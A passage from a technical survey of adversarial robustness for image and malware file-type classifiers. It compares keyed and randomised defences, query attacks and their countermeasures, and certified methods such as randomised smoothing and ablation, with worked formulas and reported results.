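Rusu and colleagues also proposed a keyed defence that their own attack did not fully break. Lossy Implicit Network Activation Coding (LINAC) replaces the permutation with a more complicated secret step:

1. Start a small neural network from secret random weights. The network takes the position of a pixel and outputs a colour.
2. Train this network to reproduce the image, in ten passes over the pixels in a secret order.
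3. For each pixel, read off 256 numbers from the middle layer of the small network and use them in place of the pixel's three colour values.

An ordinary classifier then learns to recognise images from these numbers. The key is a 64-bit seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the pixels for all images. Encoding an image takes about as much computation as classifying it, so the defence roughly doubles the computation needed for a prediction.

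With the correct key, the classifier had 93.08% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Rusu and colleagues also tried 100,000 random keys, testing each on 100 images. The average accuracy was about 30% and the best was 57%. They then attacked the system without the key in several ways:

| Source of the perturbations | Accuracy left at 8/255 | Accuracy left at Euclidean distance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten LINAC models trained with other keys | 75.64% | 83.48% |
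| Ten models trained on reconstructed images, using BPDA | 51.17% | 71.89% |
| One publicly available network with adversarial training | 39.20% | 71.92% |
| All of these and two other networks together | 37.04% | 68.41% |
| Parametric bypass | 35.32% | 61.23% |

The bypass replaced the secret step with a single convolutional layer. With this substitute, the classifier had 95.35% accuracy on clean images and 0% under PGD. The classifier is therefore no more robust than an ordinary one. The remaining protection comes from the difference between the substitute and the real encoding, because perturbations that always fooled the substitute system often failed against the real one.

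The 35.32% figure is only an upper bound on LINAC's robust accuracy. Some images classified correctly under the bypass attack may have been misclassified under the other attacks, but Rusu and colleagues give no combined result. A single layer is also a crude approximation of a step that trains a new network on every image, and a better one might lower accuracy further. Rusu and colleagues do not claim that the classifier is robust.

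In the table, perturbations from the publicly available network did almost as much damage at 8/255 as the bypass, and making them required no knowledge of LINAC. Keeping the key secret does nothing to stop such attacks. The adversarially trained network in PRBench kept more accuracy, 46.34%, even against an attacker who knew everything about it, though its clean accuracy was about nine points lower than LINAC's.

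No later paper appears to have broken LINAC. Two studies weaken the case for implicit neural representations, the kind of encoding it uses, but both examine classifiers that take the weights of the small fitted network as input instead of its middle layer, and neither involves a secret key.

Shor, Fetaya and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers*, found that classifiers whose input is the weights of a small network fitted to each image are more robust than ordinary ones to gradient-based attacks. They attribute this to obfuscated gradients, because an attacker must compute gradients through the whole fitting process. Gradient-free attacks exposed the limits of this protection.

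In 2026, Kim, Lee and colleagues went further in *Adversarial Robustness of Implicit Neural Representation-Based Classifiers*. They trained fast models to imitate the fitting process and ran standard attacks through them, which reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

Their attacker could run the real fitting process and train the imitation on its results. Someone attacking LINAC cannot do this without the key, so the result does not apply directly. But it suggests that fitting a network to each image offers little protection on its own, and that LINAC therefore depends on its key.

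### Gmail's file-type classifier

Google uses a keyed input in Gmail, which scans attachments for malware and sends each file to a scanner that specialises in its type. A neural network named Magika helps identify the type from three 512-byte samples, taken from the beginning, middle and end of the file. Google had published Magika with the same weights that Gmail used, so anyone could compute its gradients.

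In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) worked with the Gmail team to test how an attacker could exploit Magika. Changing 13 bytes made Magika misidentify 90% of files, and the files still worked. A misidentified file can end up at the wrong scanner, but an attacker would also have to get past Gmail's other checks.

The obvious remedy is to give Gmail a private model that differs from the public one. The attacker then has to train substitute models and hope that the changes transfer. Nasr and colleagues tried several versions of this idea:

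- **New random seed.** They retrained the same design from different random starting weights. With ten changed bytes, the success rate fell from 90% to 35% when the attacker had one substitute. With many substitutes, the attack became almost as effective as a direct one.
- **Different architecture.** Changing the size and number of layers made transfer harder, but attackers could again improve their results by training a varied set of substitutes.
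- **Secret choice of bytes.** The private model read bytes from slightly different places in the file. Attackers who trained up to 4,096 variants succeeded more than 90% of the time.
- **Unrelated gradients.** They adjusted the public model so that its gradients pointed in different directions from the private model's. This helped against an attacker with one substitute, but much less against an attacker who trained several in the same way.

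Adversarial training against changes of up to ten bytes lowered clean accuracy from 99% to 97%, and training against 15 bytes lowered it to below 90%. Attackers who changed more bytes than the training covered still succeeded almost every time.

The random seed and the choice of bytes are secrets too, but an attacker can train many models to cover their likely values. Nasr and colleagues wanted a secret with far more possible values, each of which changes what the model learns. They took it from the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used encryption method.

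Their defence splits the 1,536 bytes into 96 blocks of 16 and puts each block through one round of AES with a secret key. The private model trains and runs on the scrambled bytes. Full AES has at least ten rounds, which would leave very little for a classifier to learn from. Even a few rounds reduced accuracy considerably. Nasr and colleagues describe the drop in accuracy from a single round as small, but show it only in a graph. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

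The defence was tested by training 512 substitute models with other keys and searching for changes that fooled all of them. These attacks succeeded 20% of the time when they changed 50 bytes. Google has since deployed the defence in Gmail.

The improvement from 90% at 13 bytes to 20% at 50 bytes has two causes. The later defence used secret scrambling, and its attacker had only substitutes instead of the exact weights. The scrambling probably accounts for most of the improvement, because hiding the weights without a key gave little protection against attackers with many substitutes.

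### One round of AES and Lipton's scheme

A standard AES round replaces each byte using a public table, moves the bytes to new positions, mixes them in groups of four, and XORs the result with bytes derived from the key. Like Lipton's scheme, it uses both a permutation and an XOR, but in a different way.

| | Lipton's permutation and mask | One AES round in Gmail |
|---|---|---|
| Secret part | The permutation and the mask | Only the key bytes in the XOR |
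| Time of use | Before the attack | After the attack |
| Lifetime of the key | One message | Every file, until Google retrains the model |
| Effect of one change by the attacker | One flipped bit at the decoder | Up to four changed bytes at the classifier |
| Reversed afterwards | Yes | No |
| Evidence of security | A proof | Tests with substitute models |

Lipton's scheme leaves the number of errors unchanged, but the AES round spreads each change to several bytes, so 50 changed bytes can become up to 200. The defence relies on the attacker being unable to predict the bytes the classifier receives. But the same spreading makes similar files less alike, which helps explain why accuracy falls with each additional round.

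Nasr and colleagues scramble each block separately, so identical blocks always produce identical output. Cryptographers avoid this mode because it reveals patterns in the data, but the classifier needs those patterns to recognise a file type. Accuracy fell sharply with another standard mode, in which each block's output also depends on the blocks before it.

A single round is very weak encryption, because anyone who could see a few inputs and their scrambled versions could recover the key. Gmail's attackers see neither the scrambled bytes nor the private model, so the defence depends on Google keeping both hidden.

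Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could still succeed with full access or by testing a very large number of files. They do not test an attacker who obtains the private weights but not the key, which is the situation the parametric bypass exploits. A single linear layer could not imitate an AES round, because the byte table is not linear, but a larger substitute might.

The limit of 50 bytes is also less meaningful than a limit on changes to an image. An altered image has to look the same to a person, but an altered malicious file only has to keep working, so attackers can often change many more than 50 bytes. If they change enough bytes, even random changes fool the defended classifier.

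Nasr and colleagues suspect the method works here because file types differ so clearly that a network can still tell them apart after scrambling. They do not know whether it would work on tasks with subtler patterns. The heavy loss of accuracy on ImageNet when all pixels were permuted suggests that photographs would be difficult.

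## One attempt, many attempts and many queries

A keyed classifier gives the same answer each time someone submits the same file, but a classifier that draws fresh random numbers may not. The protection from fresh randomness therefore depends on how many times an attacker can try.

### One attempt against two models

The earlier two-model example covered a single image. If an attacker can fool each model on every image, but never both with the same perturbation, tossing a coin to choose between them raises robust accuracy against one attempt from 0 to 1/2.

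Real pairs of models share many of their weaknesses. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* sorts images into five groups according to what an attacker can do to them. The table applies this grouping to two models, A and B, using invented proportions for the groups. The last four columns give the percentage of all images on which the attacker causes a misclassification.

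| What the attacker can do | Share of images | A alone | B alone | Coin toss, one attempt | Coin toss, unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fool either model, but not both at once | 10% | 10 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Fool both with one perturbation | 35% | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Fool only A | 5% | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Fool only B | 9% | 0 | 9 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Fool neither | 41% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | 50 | 54 | 47 | 59 |

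Let a and b be the error rates of the two models under attack, and s the share of images in the top row. Adding up the groups gives the error rate of the coin toss against a single attempt:

(a + b − s) / 2.

This is lower than both a and b exactly when s is larger than the difference between a and b. In the table, s is 10% and the difference is 4%, so the coin toss helps. If s were 2%, the formula would give 51%, and the defender would do better to use A every time.

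A biased coin never beats both of these options. As the probability of choosing A goes from 0 to 1, the error rate follows two straight lines that meet at 1/2, so it is lowest either there or at one of the ends. Choosing among more models can lower the error rate further, but if each of M models has error rate e, choosing among them at random can never bring it below e/M.

### The case for mixtures

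Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, make a more general argument for mixing models. They treat two-class classification as a game between a defender and an attacker. Given any deterministic classifier, the defender finds the best attack on it, adds a second classifier that does as well as possible against that attack, and chooses between the two at random. Pinot and colleagues prove that, with suitable probabilities, the mixture does better against its own best attack than the original classifier does against its own.

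The theorem depends on penalising the attacker. In one version, the attacker incurs a penalty λ, between 0 and 1, for each input they change. The defender uses the second classifier with a probability below λ, so an attack that fools only that classifier succeeds too rarely to justify the penalty. Standard robustness tests have no such penalty, so the attacker can exploit the second classifier without losing anything.

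The theorem also does not rule out a better deterministic classifier. For any given classifier, some mixture does better, but another deterministic classifier may beat that mixture, as adding the two models' scores did in the earlier example.

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proves that when the attacker and defender can both randomise, the game always has approximate equilibria, in which neither side can gain much by changing only its own strategy. The proof does not establish how accurate the classifier will be at such an equilibrium.

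### Attacks that fell between the models

Pinot and colleagues built a mixture for CIFAR-10. They used an adversarially trained network 80% of the time and a second network, trained on adversarial examples for the first, the other 20%. Under a PGD attack on the exact average loss, the mixture had 55% accuracy, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone.

Hassan Dbouk and Naresh Shanbhag showed in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that this gain was an artefact of PGD, which had failed to find perturbations that fool one of the models. For each model in turn, their attack, ARC, estimates the smallest perturbation that would fool that model, combines it with the perturbation found so far, and keeps the result only if accuracy does not rise.

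They rebuilt the mixture with a small network, ResNet-20. The mixture's accuracy was 61.1% under PGD on the average loss and 40.7% under ARC. The adversarially trained network alone had 45.7%, so randomising had made the defence worse. Restarting PGD from ten random points did not reveal the problem and slightly raised measured accuracy, to 63.0%, because the restarts select the perturbation with the highest average loss, which may fool fewer models.

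The coin-toss formula helps explain the failure. The second network has almost no robustness of its own, so its error rate under attack is close to 100%, compared with about 54% for the first. An even mixture would therefore help only if s were above 46% of all images. This would require that, on more than five-sixths of the images where the attacker can fool the first network, no single perturbation fools both networks.

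Testing whether attacks transfer between models is a poor way to estimate s. Dbouk and Shanbhag also examined three networks that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. Each network classified about 87% of images correctly when the perturbation was computed for one of the others. Choosing among the three at random gave 43.4% accuracy under PGD on the average loss, but only 14.9% under ARC. ARC therefore fooled about 2.6 of the three networks per image on average, so most images had a perturbation that fooled at least two networks at once.

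Some random mixtures do give a gain that survives ARC. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* reports these results for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255:

| Defence | Accuracy under ARC |
|---|---|
| One adversarially trained network | 42.0% |
| Random choice among five, trained independently | 45.8% |
| Random choice among five, trained to work as a mixture | 47.4% |

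The defender trains each new network on images made by attacking the current mixture, including the new network. The gain is far below the theoretical limit. If all five networks were as robust as the single one and had no shared weaknesses, accuracy would reach about 88%.

With four networks, choosing one at random gave 46.4% accuracy, about the same as the 46.3% from running all four and adding their scores. The defender saves computation on each prediction but must still train and store all four.

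### When the attacker can try again

All the figures for mixtures so far assume one attempt. Suppose a perturbed image fools the classifier on a share q of the random draws, and every submission gets a new draw. The probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1−q)ⁿ.

For q = 0.1, the attacker's chance of at least one success is 10% after one attempt, 65% after ten and 88% after 20. If the defence tosses a coin to choose between two models with no shared weaknesses, q is 1/2, and the chance rises to 75% after two attempts and 99.9% after ten.

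The last column of the first table shows the effect on a more realistic pair of models. An attacker with unlimited attempts eventually succeeds on the 59% of images where either model can be fooled. The coin toss therefore lowers the error rate from 50% to 47% against one attempt but raises it to 59% against unlimited attempts. A deterministic model may be wrong on more images at first, but resubmitting the same image does not change its answer.

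In a 2023 paper, Lucas and colleagues compared random defences with fixed-seed versions and argued that randomness "helps persistent attackers and hinders evaluators". One difficulty for evaluators is that an average over images and draws can hide how the errors are distributed. Suppose two defences each have 90% accuracy under attack. Against the first, every attacked image succeeds on 10% of the draws. Against the second, 10% of the images always succeed and the rest never do. A test with one draw per image cannot distinguish them, but after 20 attempts per image the attacker has succeeded on 88% of images against the first defence and only 10% against the second.

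How much this matters depends on the system. Someone sending malware through a filter can send many messages and needs only one to get through. An attacker with q = 0.1 has a 27% chance of getting through a door that locks after three failed attempts.

The defender could compute the random draw from the image and a secret key, so the same file always gets the same answer. But the attacker could then change one colour value by a single step and get a new draw. A majority vote over many draws usually defeats the attack when q is below 1/2, but makes it almost certain to succeed when q is above 1/2.

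Lipton's adversary also gets a new chance with each message. With a long, well-chosen code, this hardly matters because each attempt is very unlikely to succeed. If decoding fails once in a billion messages, an adversary who attacks a million of them has about a 0.1% chance of causing a failure. Against random image defences, each attempt is far too likely to succeed for repeated attempts to be harmless.

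### Searching with scores alone

Query attackers need many answers just to find a perturbation. Many services return a score for each class, and the attacker uses these scores to track the *margin*, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The classifier makes a mistake when the margin falls below zero.

One method is random search, in which the attacker makes a small random change to the image, submits the result, and keeps the change if the margin has fallen. The Square attack, among the strongest of this kind, changes square patches of the image. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, ran it on an undefended CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 12.75/255. It succeeded on every image, using 115 queries on average.

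Other attacks estimate the gradient. They choose a random direction u, move the image a small distance μ along it, and compute

(margin after the move − margin before) / μ · u.

Averaged over many directions, this approximates the gradient, which the attacker can then use much as PGD does.

Both methods compare scores that differ only slightly, so a little noise can make them fail. Suppose a change lowers the margin by 0.01, and the defence adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each reading. The difference between two readings then has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √2, or about 0.07. If the noise follows a bell curve, the attacker sees the margin fall only 56% of the time.

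The attacker can submit each image k times and average the readings, which divides the noise by √k. In this example, ten readings of each image give the right answer 67% of the time and 100 readings give it 92% of the time. But each comparison takes k times as many queries. With a limit of 10,000 queries and k = 100, the attacker can test only about 100 changes.

### Random noise and random scaling

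Qin and colleagues add the noise to the image. Others add it to the network's internal features or to its logits, the raw class scores from which the network computes probabilities. Because this noise can change the predicted class, it lowers accuracy somewhat on clean images.

Random Logit Scaling avoids that drawback. For each query, it draws a random positive number m and multiplies all the logits by it, which leaves their order unchanged. With two classes whose logits differ by 2, the top class normally has a probability of 88%. The service reports 73% when m = 0.5 and almost 100% when m = 10.

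Dashtbani and colleagues tested these random defences against the Square attack on a CIFAR-10 network, allowing up to 10,000 queries per image. The table gives the attack's success rate by the number of readings averaged at each step.

| Random defence | 1 reading | 25 readings | 100 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on the image, standard deviation 0.01 | 89.8% | 97.0% | 83.7% |
| Noise on the image, standard deviation 0.02 | 79.0% | 94.9% | 84.9% |
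| Noise on internal features | 70.9% | 84.9% | 83.9% |
| Noise on the logits | 66.2% | 87.2% | 84.4% |
| Random Logit Scaling, m from 0.5 to 10 | 59.9% | 62.5% | 74.1% |
| Random Logit Scaling, m from 0.5 to 1,000 | 43.1% | 75.7% | 73.2% |

Averaging helped against every defence. For noise on the image, 25 readings worked better than 100, probably because 100 readings leave the attack too few steps. The best number depends on the defence, so testing only one value may miss it. An earlier test in the same paper used at most ten readings, and at ten the widest version of Random Logit Scaling held the attack to 42.5%.

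An attacker may also do better against Random Logit Scaling without averaging. The defence multiplies every logit by the same random number m, which leaves the ratio of any two gaps between logits unchanged. If the logits are 5, 3 and 1, the gap between first and second is half the gap between first and third, whatever m is. This ratio reaches zero when the two leading classes tie, so an attacker could use it to guide the search without repeating any query.

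In the paper's threat model, the service returns the scaled logits, so an attacker can easily compute the ratio. An attacker who sees only probabilities can recover the same gaps by taking logarithms, unless m is so large that the smaller probabilities round to zero. Dashtbani and colleagues tested averaging but not this attack, so their figures may considerably overstate the protection.

### Misleading scores without randomness

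If an attacker can average away random noise, a defender might prefer to return false scores that are the same every time. Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), a 2022 defence, does this by adjusting the scores so that, over parts of the margin's range, the reported margin rises when the true margin falls, and an ordinary search gets stuck.

Dashtbani and colleagues' Pendulum attack gets past this by changing direction. It starts by looking for changes that lower the reported margin. After a set number of failed attempts in a row, it looks for changes that raise the margin, and it switches back when that stops working. Against the wave-shaped version of AAA, the ordinary Square attack succeeded 45.8% of the time. Switching direction after ten failures in a row raised the success rate to 81.4%, but successful attacks took about 2,900 queries on average instead of 115.

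Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, describe a similar attack on AAA and a new defence meant to withstand it. Dashed Line Defense is also deterministic. It divides the range of possible margins into intervals of length τ. For a true margin L in an interval that starts at b, it reports one of two values:

high: b + hτ + (1−h)(L−b)

low: b + hτ − h(L−b)

Here h is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The defence divides each interval into narrow strips and alternates between the two formulas from one strip to the next. With the paper's settings, τ = 6 and h = 0.3, it reports a true margin of 3.06 as 0.88. It reports a true margin of 2.94, which is better for the attacker, as 3.86. The search therefore rejects the better image. Reversing direction does not help for long, because the next strip may follow the other formula.

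A version that picks a formula at random for each query would be easier to break, so Fu and colleagues recommend the deterministic version. They point out that an attacker could repeat a query until both values appear, then use only the higher one, which falls when the true margin falls. If both values are equally likely, this takes three queries on average, not the five given in the paper, because after the first answer each new query has an even chance of showing the other value.

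On ImageNet, after a Square attack with 2,500 queries, accuracy was 1.6% for an undefended network and 72.3% for the defended one. The defended network's lowest accuracy in any adaptive test was 60.9%, under a version of the attack that sometimes accepts a worse image to escape a local optimum. But that version is weak in general, since even the undefended network had 58.1% accuracy against it.

The paper does not test a more direct attack. Within each interval, the high formula always gives values above b + hτ and the low formula gives values below it. An attacker who knows τ and h can therefore tell which formula the defence used and solve it for L. For example, a reported margin of 3.86 is above 1.8, so the true margin is (3.86 − 1.8)/0.7, or 2.94. The attacker can correct every answer this way and run the ordinary attack as if there were no defence. Keeping τ and h secret would make them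 a key, but the key would be only two numbers and would stay the same for every query.

### Gradient Confusion

The Gradient Confusion Defense is harder to undo because it uses information that a query attacker lacks. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, compute how the network's logits respond to changes in the image, then adjust the reported probabilities so that the gradient an attacker infers from them points away from the true one. The adjustment keeps the predicted class and limits the total change to the probabilities.

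This defence is deterministic too, so an attacker who averages repeated answers gets the same false score. On CIFAR-10, the Square attack with 1,000 queries succeeded 99.4% of the time on an undefended network and 30.7% on the defended one.

The adaptive tests are less convincing. They show little about what a well-adapted attacker could do, because the adaptive attacks succeeded less often than the ordinary Square attack they were meant to improve. On the same defended ImageNet vision transformer, Square succeeded 33.8% of the time, compared with 24.0% for averaging ten readings and 30.1% for the Pendulum attack. Javeri and colleagues nevertheless take 30.1% as the worst case.

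A longer attack might also do better, since the main tests allowed only 1,000 queries. Over 100 steps on ten CIFAR-10 images, the inferred direction differed from the true one by an average of about 25 to 28 degrees. For small random changes, the probability of misjudging whether a change helps is roughly this angle divided by 180 degrees. An error of 28 degrees would therefore mislead the attacker about one time in six, which slows a search but does not stop it.

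Random Logit Scaling, Dashed Line Defense and Gradient Confusion all leave the predicted label unchanged. Every adversarial example for the undefended network therefore still works, including those computed on a substitute network. An attacker can also ignore the scores and search using labels alone. This typically takes thousands of queries instead of dozens, but these defences do not slow it.

Therefore, none of the three can protect a network better than returning only the label does. They make sense only for services whose users need the scores, and those users receive distorted ones. On ImageNet, Gradient Confusion changed the probabilities by a total of 0.58 on average, out of a possible 2.

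## Where randomness does give a proof

Researchers tested the defences described so far by attacking them, so each result holds only until someone finds a better attack. A few other uses of random inputs come with a theorem that covers every attack within a stated limit. None of them needs a key shared with the person who prepares the input.

The best-known method is randomised smoothing, which turns any classifier f into a new classifier g. To classify an image, g makes many copies, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy, runs f on all of them and returns the most common answer. Let pA be the share of noisy copies that f puts in the most common class, and pB the share for the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no perturbation δ can change g's answer if its Euclidean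 (L2) length is less than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the Φ used earlier. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because 90% of a standard bell curve lies below 1.28. The theorem assumes nothing about f, which can be a network of any size or design.

### Why the noisy copies overlap

The noisy copies of x form a cloud centred on x, and those of x + δ form the same cloud shifted by δ. If δ is small compared with σ, most noisy images from one cloud could almost as easily have come from the other. Since f gives a noisy image the same label whichever cloud it came from, the vote cannot change much.

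With σ = 0.5 and a perturbation of length 0.25, the clouds overlap by 80%, so a class can lose at most 20 percentage points of the vote. A class that started with 90% keeps at least 70%. This argument alone guarantees the answer for perturbations up to length 0.52. Cohen and colleagues get a larger radius by finding the worst possible f.

Suppose f puts 90% of the cloud around x in class A. In the worst case, where A loses the most votes when the cloud moves, f assigns to A the points that are common in the original cloud and rare in the moved one. How much rarer a point becomes depends only on how far it lies in the direction of δ, so the worst f has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, with class A on the same side as x. For 90% of the original cloud to lie on that side, the boundary must be 1.28σ, or 0.64, from x. A perturbation of that length moves the centre of the cloud onto the boundary,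 where A gets half of the votes, and any shorter perturbation leaves A with a majority.

In symbols, A's share after the perturbation is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ. The runner-up's share is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ). Class A stays ahead as long as the first value is larger than the second, and solving for ‖δ‖ gives the formula for R. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1,

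R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64.

Nobody can improve this formula without knowing more about f. Cohen and colleagues prove that for any longer perturbation, some f with the same vote shares would make g change its answer.

Smoothing's guarantee depends on the overlap of the two clouds instead of a secret permutation and mask like Lipton's. The attacker may know f, σ and the whole procedure, because the overlap limits the damage for any δ. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) gives a general form of the argument, in which a distance between two noise distributions determines how much the vote can change.

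Those defences lost their protection when the network was trained to tolerate mild random transformations. Here the same kind of training helps, because a network that tolerates noise better has a higher pA and so a larger guaranteed radius. Smoothing does not make every classifier safer, though. If f is linear, g gives the same answers as f, and R is the true distance to the boundary. Ford and colleagues applied this relationship in reverse, using the error rate under noise to predict how close the nearest error must be.

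The guaranteed radius is small compared with the attacks in earlier sections. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, whereas a radius of 0.64 only covers changing every value by about 3/255. Certifying a radius of 1.74 with σ = 0.5 would require f to give the same answer on about 99.97% of the noisy copies. More noise would give a larger radius for the same vote, but it would also make the image harder to recognise, and the noise in this example is already about 43 times as long as the largest perturbation it protects against.

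### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and 100,000 new ones to measure its share. They then compute a lower bound on pA from the count, with 99.9% confidence, and use one minus that bound for pB. If the bound is 1/2 or less, the procedure abstains. For example, if the network assigns 9,000 out of 10,000 copies to class A, the lower bound is about 0.89, and the certified radius is 0.61 instead of the 0.64 it would be if pA were known to be 0.9.

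The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 agree, the true share could be as low as 99.93%, so the procedure cannot certify more than about 3.2σ.

The confidence statement requires noise that is independent of the image. An attacker who knew all 10,000 draws in advance could look for an image on which those draws misrepresent the vote. The defender should therefore draw new noise for each image, much as Lipton's sender uses a new key for each message. Unlike the key, the noise does not have to be shared.

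The error limit applies to each submission separately, so a persistent attacker gets more chances. But when the vote is unanimous, the defender can lower the limit from one error in a thousand to one in a million, and still certify the same radius, by using only twice as many copies.

Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet with a graphics card of the time. Prediction without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, since 100 copies are often enough. With 100 copies, the classifier abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% when it used 10,000. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can force the classifier to abstain by pushing the vote close to a tie. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it guarantees only that the majority stays the same within the radius.

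### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the classifier gets right with a guarantee of at least that radius. Unlike accuracy under attack, it is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, apart from the small sampling error.

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5 and 37% at 1.0. Much of the later progress came from diffusion models. A 2023 method by Carlini and colleagues uses the same components as DiffPure, but it removes the noise in a single step and takes a vote over thousands of noisy copies, so the theorem applies to it.

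Adding more noise makes it possible to certify larger radii but lowers accuracy. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) therefore chooses the noise level separately for each image. An attacker might then try to change the choice of noise level instead of the label, so the method also smooths the model that makes this choice. The guaranteed radius is the smaller of the two models' radii.

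The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet from their tests. The classifiers with fixed noise use the 2023 method.

| Noise | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0.0% |
| Fixed, σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Chosen for each image | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

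The zero in the first row comes from the 3.2σ limit for 10,000 copies, which is 1.6 when σ = 0.5. Choosing the noise for each image avoids this sudden drop, but at every radius in the table, some fixed setting does better. The new method's advantage is that a single system works across the whole range. The 9% to 17% gains that Sun and colleagues report on ImageNet are over an earlier method that also adapts the noise to the image.

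On CIFAR-10, the highest certified accuracy in their main comparison at a radius of 0.5 was 57.0%, with fixed noise of σ = 0.25. At a radius of 1.75, which is just enough to cover a change of 8/255 to every value, the method with adaptive noise had a certified accuracy of 8.8%. Adversarially trained networks keep far higher accuracy under attack at 8/255, but without a proof. Comparing them with smoothing also puts smoothing at a disadvantage, because a certificate of radius 1.75 covers many perturbations that the 8/255 limit forbids, such as large changes to a few pixels.

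The gap is wider on ImageNet, where a 224 × 224-pixel image has 150,528 colour values. If every value changes by the same amount, a radius of 1.0 covers a change of only about 0.7/255 per value, less than the smallest step an image file can record.

Other recent methods are harder to compare. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces most of the sampling with a calculation based on a linear approximation of the network, which makes certification nearly ten times as fast. It also reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing. Its comparison uses the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, at radii from 0.5 to 3, whereas changing every CIFAR-10 value by 8/255 gives an L1 length of about 96.

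A proof does not require randomness. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds networks whose output never moves further than the input does. If such a network separates two classes by the sign of a score, and the score is 0.8, no perturbation shorter than 0.8 can change the answer. The guarantee is certain, and the network does not have to classify thousands of noisy copies of the input. Networks of this type used to perform poorly on large datasets. *LipNeXt* scales them to between one and two billion parameters and raises certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1 by up to 8% over earlier versions.

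A certificate from either method covers only perturbations within its radius. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure.

### Keeping a few pixels at random

Randomised ablation hides most of the image instead of adding noise. In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) keep k randomly chosen pixels out of d and blank out the rest. A network trained on such images classifies thousands of copies of the input, each with a different random choice of pixels, and the most common label becomes the prediction.

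Ablation can choose which pixels to keep by putting all the positions in random order and taking the first k. It is therefore the most similar to Lipton's permutation of the image defences that have a proof. The remaining pixels stay in their original places, so the network's input is incomplete but not scrambled.

Suppose an attacker changes ρ pixels in any way they like. A random choice of k pixels misses all of the altered ones with probability

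C(d−ρ, k) / C(d, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The top counts the choices that avoid the altered pixels, and the bottom counts all choices. If the choice misses every altered pixel, the clean and the attacked image leave exactly the same pixels visible, and the network gives the same answer to both. In the worst case, every other choice changes its vote. A class's share of the vote can therefore change by at most

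Δ = 1 − C(d−ρ, k) / C(d, k).

If the correct class starts with share p, it keeps a majority whenever p − Δ > 0.5.

An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If eight are altered, a random sample of k = 45 pixels contains none of them with probability about 0.62, so Δ is about 0.38. The attack cannot succeed if the correct class has more than about 88% of the votes. With 12 altered pixels, Δ exceeds 0.5, and even a unanimous vote gives no guarantee.

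The table shows how the number of pixels kept affects the result. The second and third columns are calculated from the formula, and the last two are Levine and Feizi's measurements on MNIST.

| Pixels kept | Chance of missing eight altered pixels | Vote share needed | Accuracy on clean images | Median number of altered pixels certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 81% | 69% | 90.3% | 3 |
| 45 | 62% | 88% | 96.7% | 8 |
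| 100 | 33% | No share is enough | 98.8% | 4 |

Keeping more pixels helps the network but also makes it more likely that an altered pixel gets through.

Ablation needs no counterpart to Lipton's mask, because the defender chooses which pixels to keep after the attack, and the image the attacker sees contains no information about that choice. Choosing positions carefully doesn't help the attacker either, since every set of eight pixels is equally likely to be removed. Shuffling or shifting an image moves the perturbation with it, but ablation can remove the perturbation entirely and still leave enough of the image for the network to recognise the digit.

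Blanking pixels (ablation) works better than replacing them with random values. Lee and colleagues used random values in a method published at about the same time, so the network had no indication of which pixels were genuine. Their median certificate on MNIST was four pixels, compared with eight for ablation. Similarly, in coding theory, a decoder can repair a bit marked as missing more easily than one that may be wrong.

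Ablation reduces accuracy more on photographs. On CIFAR-10, keeping 75 of the 1,024 pixels gave a median certificate of seven pixels and 78.3% accuracy, compared with 93.0% for an ordinary network. On ImageNet, the best setting certified 16 pixels with 61.0% accuracy, compared with 76.2% for an ordinary network.

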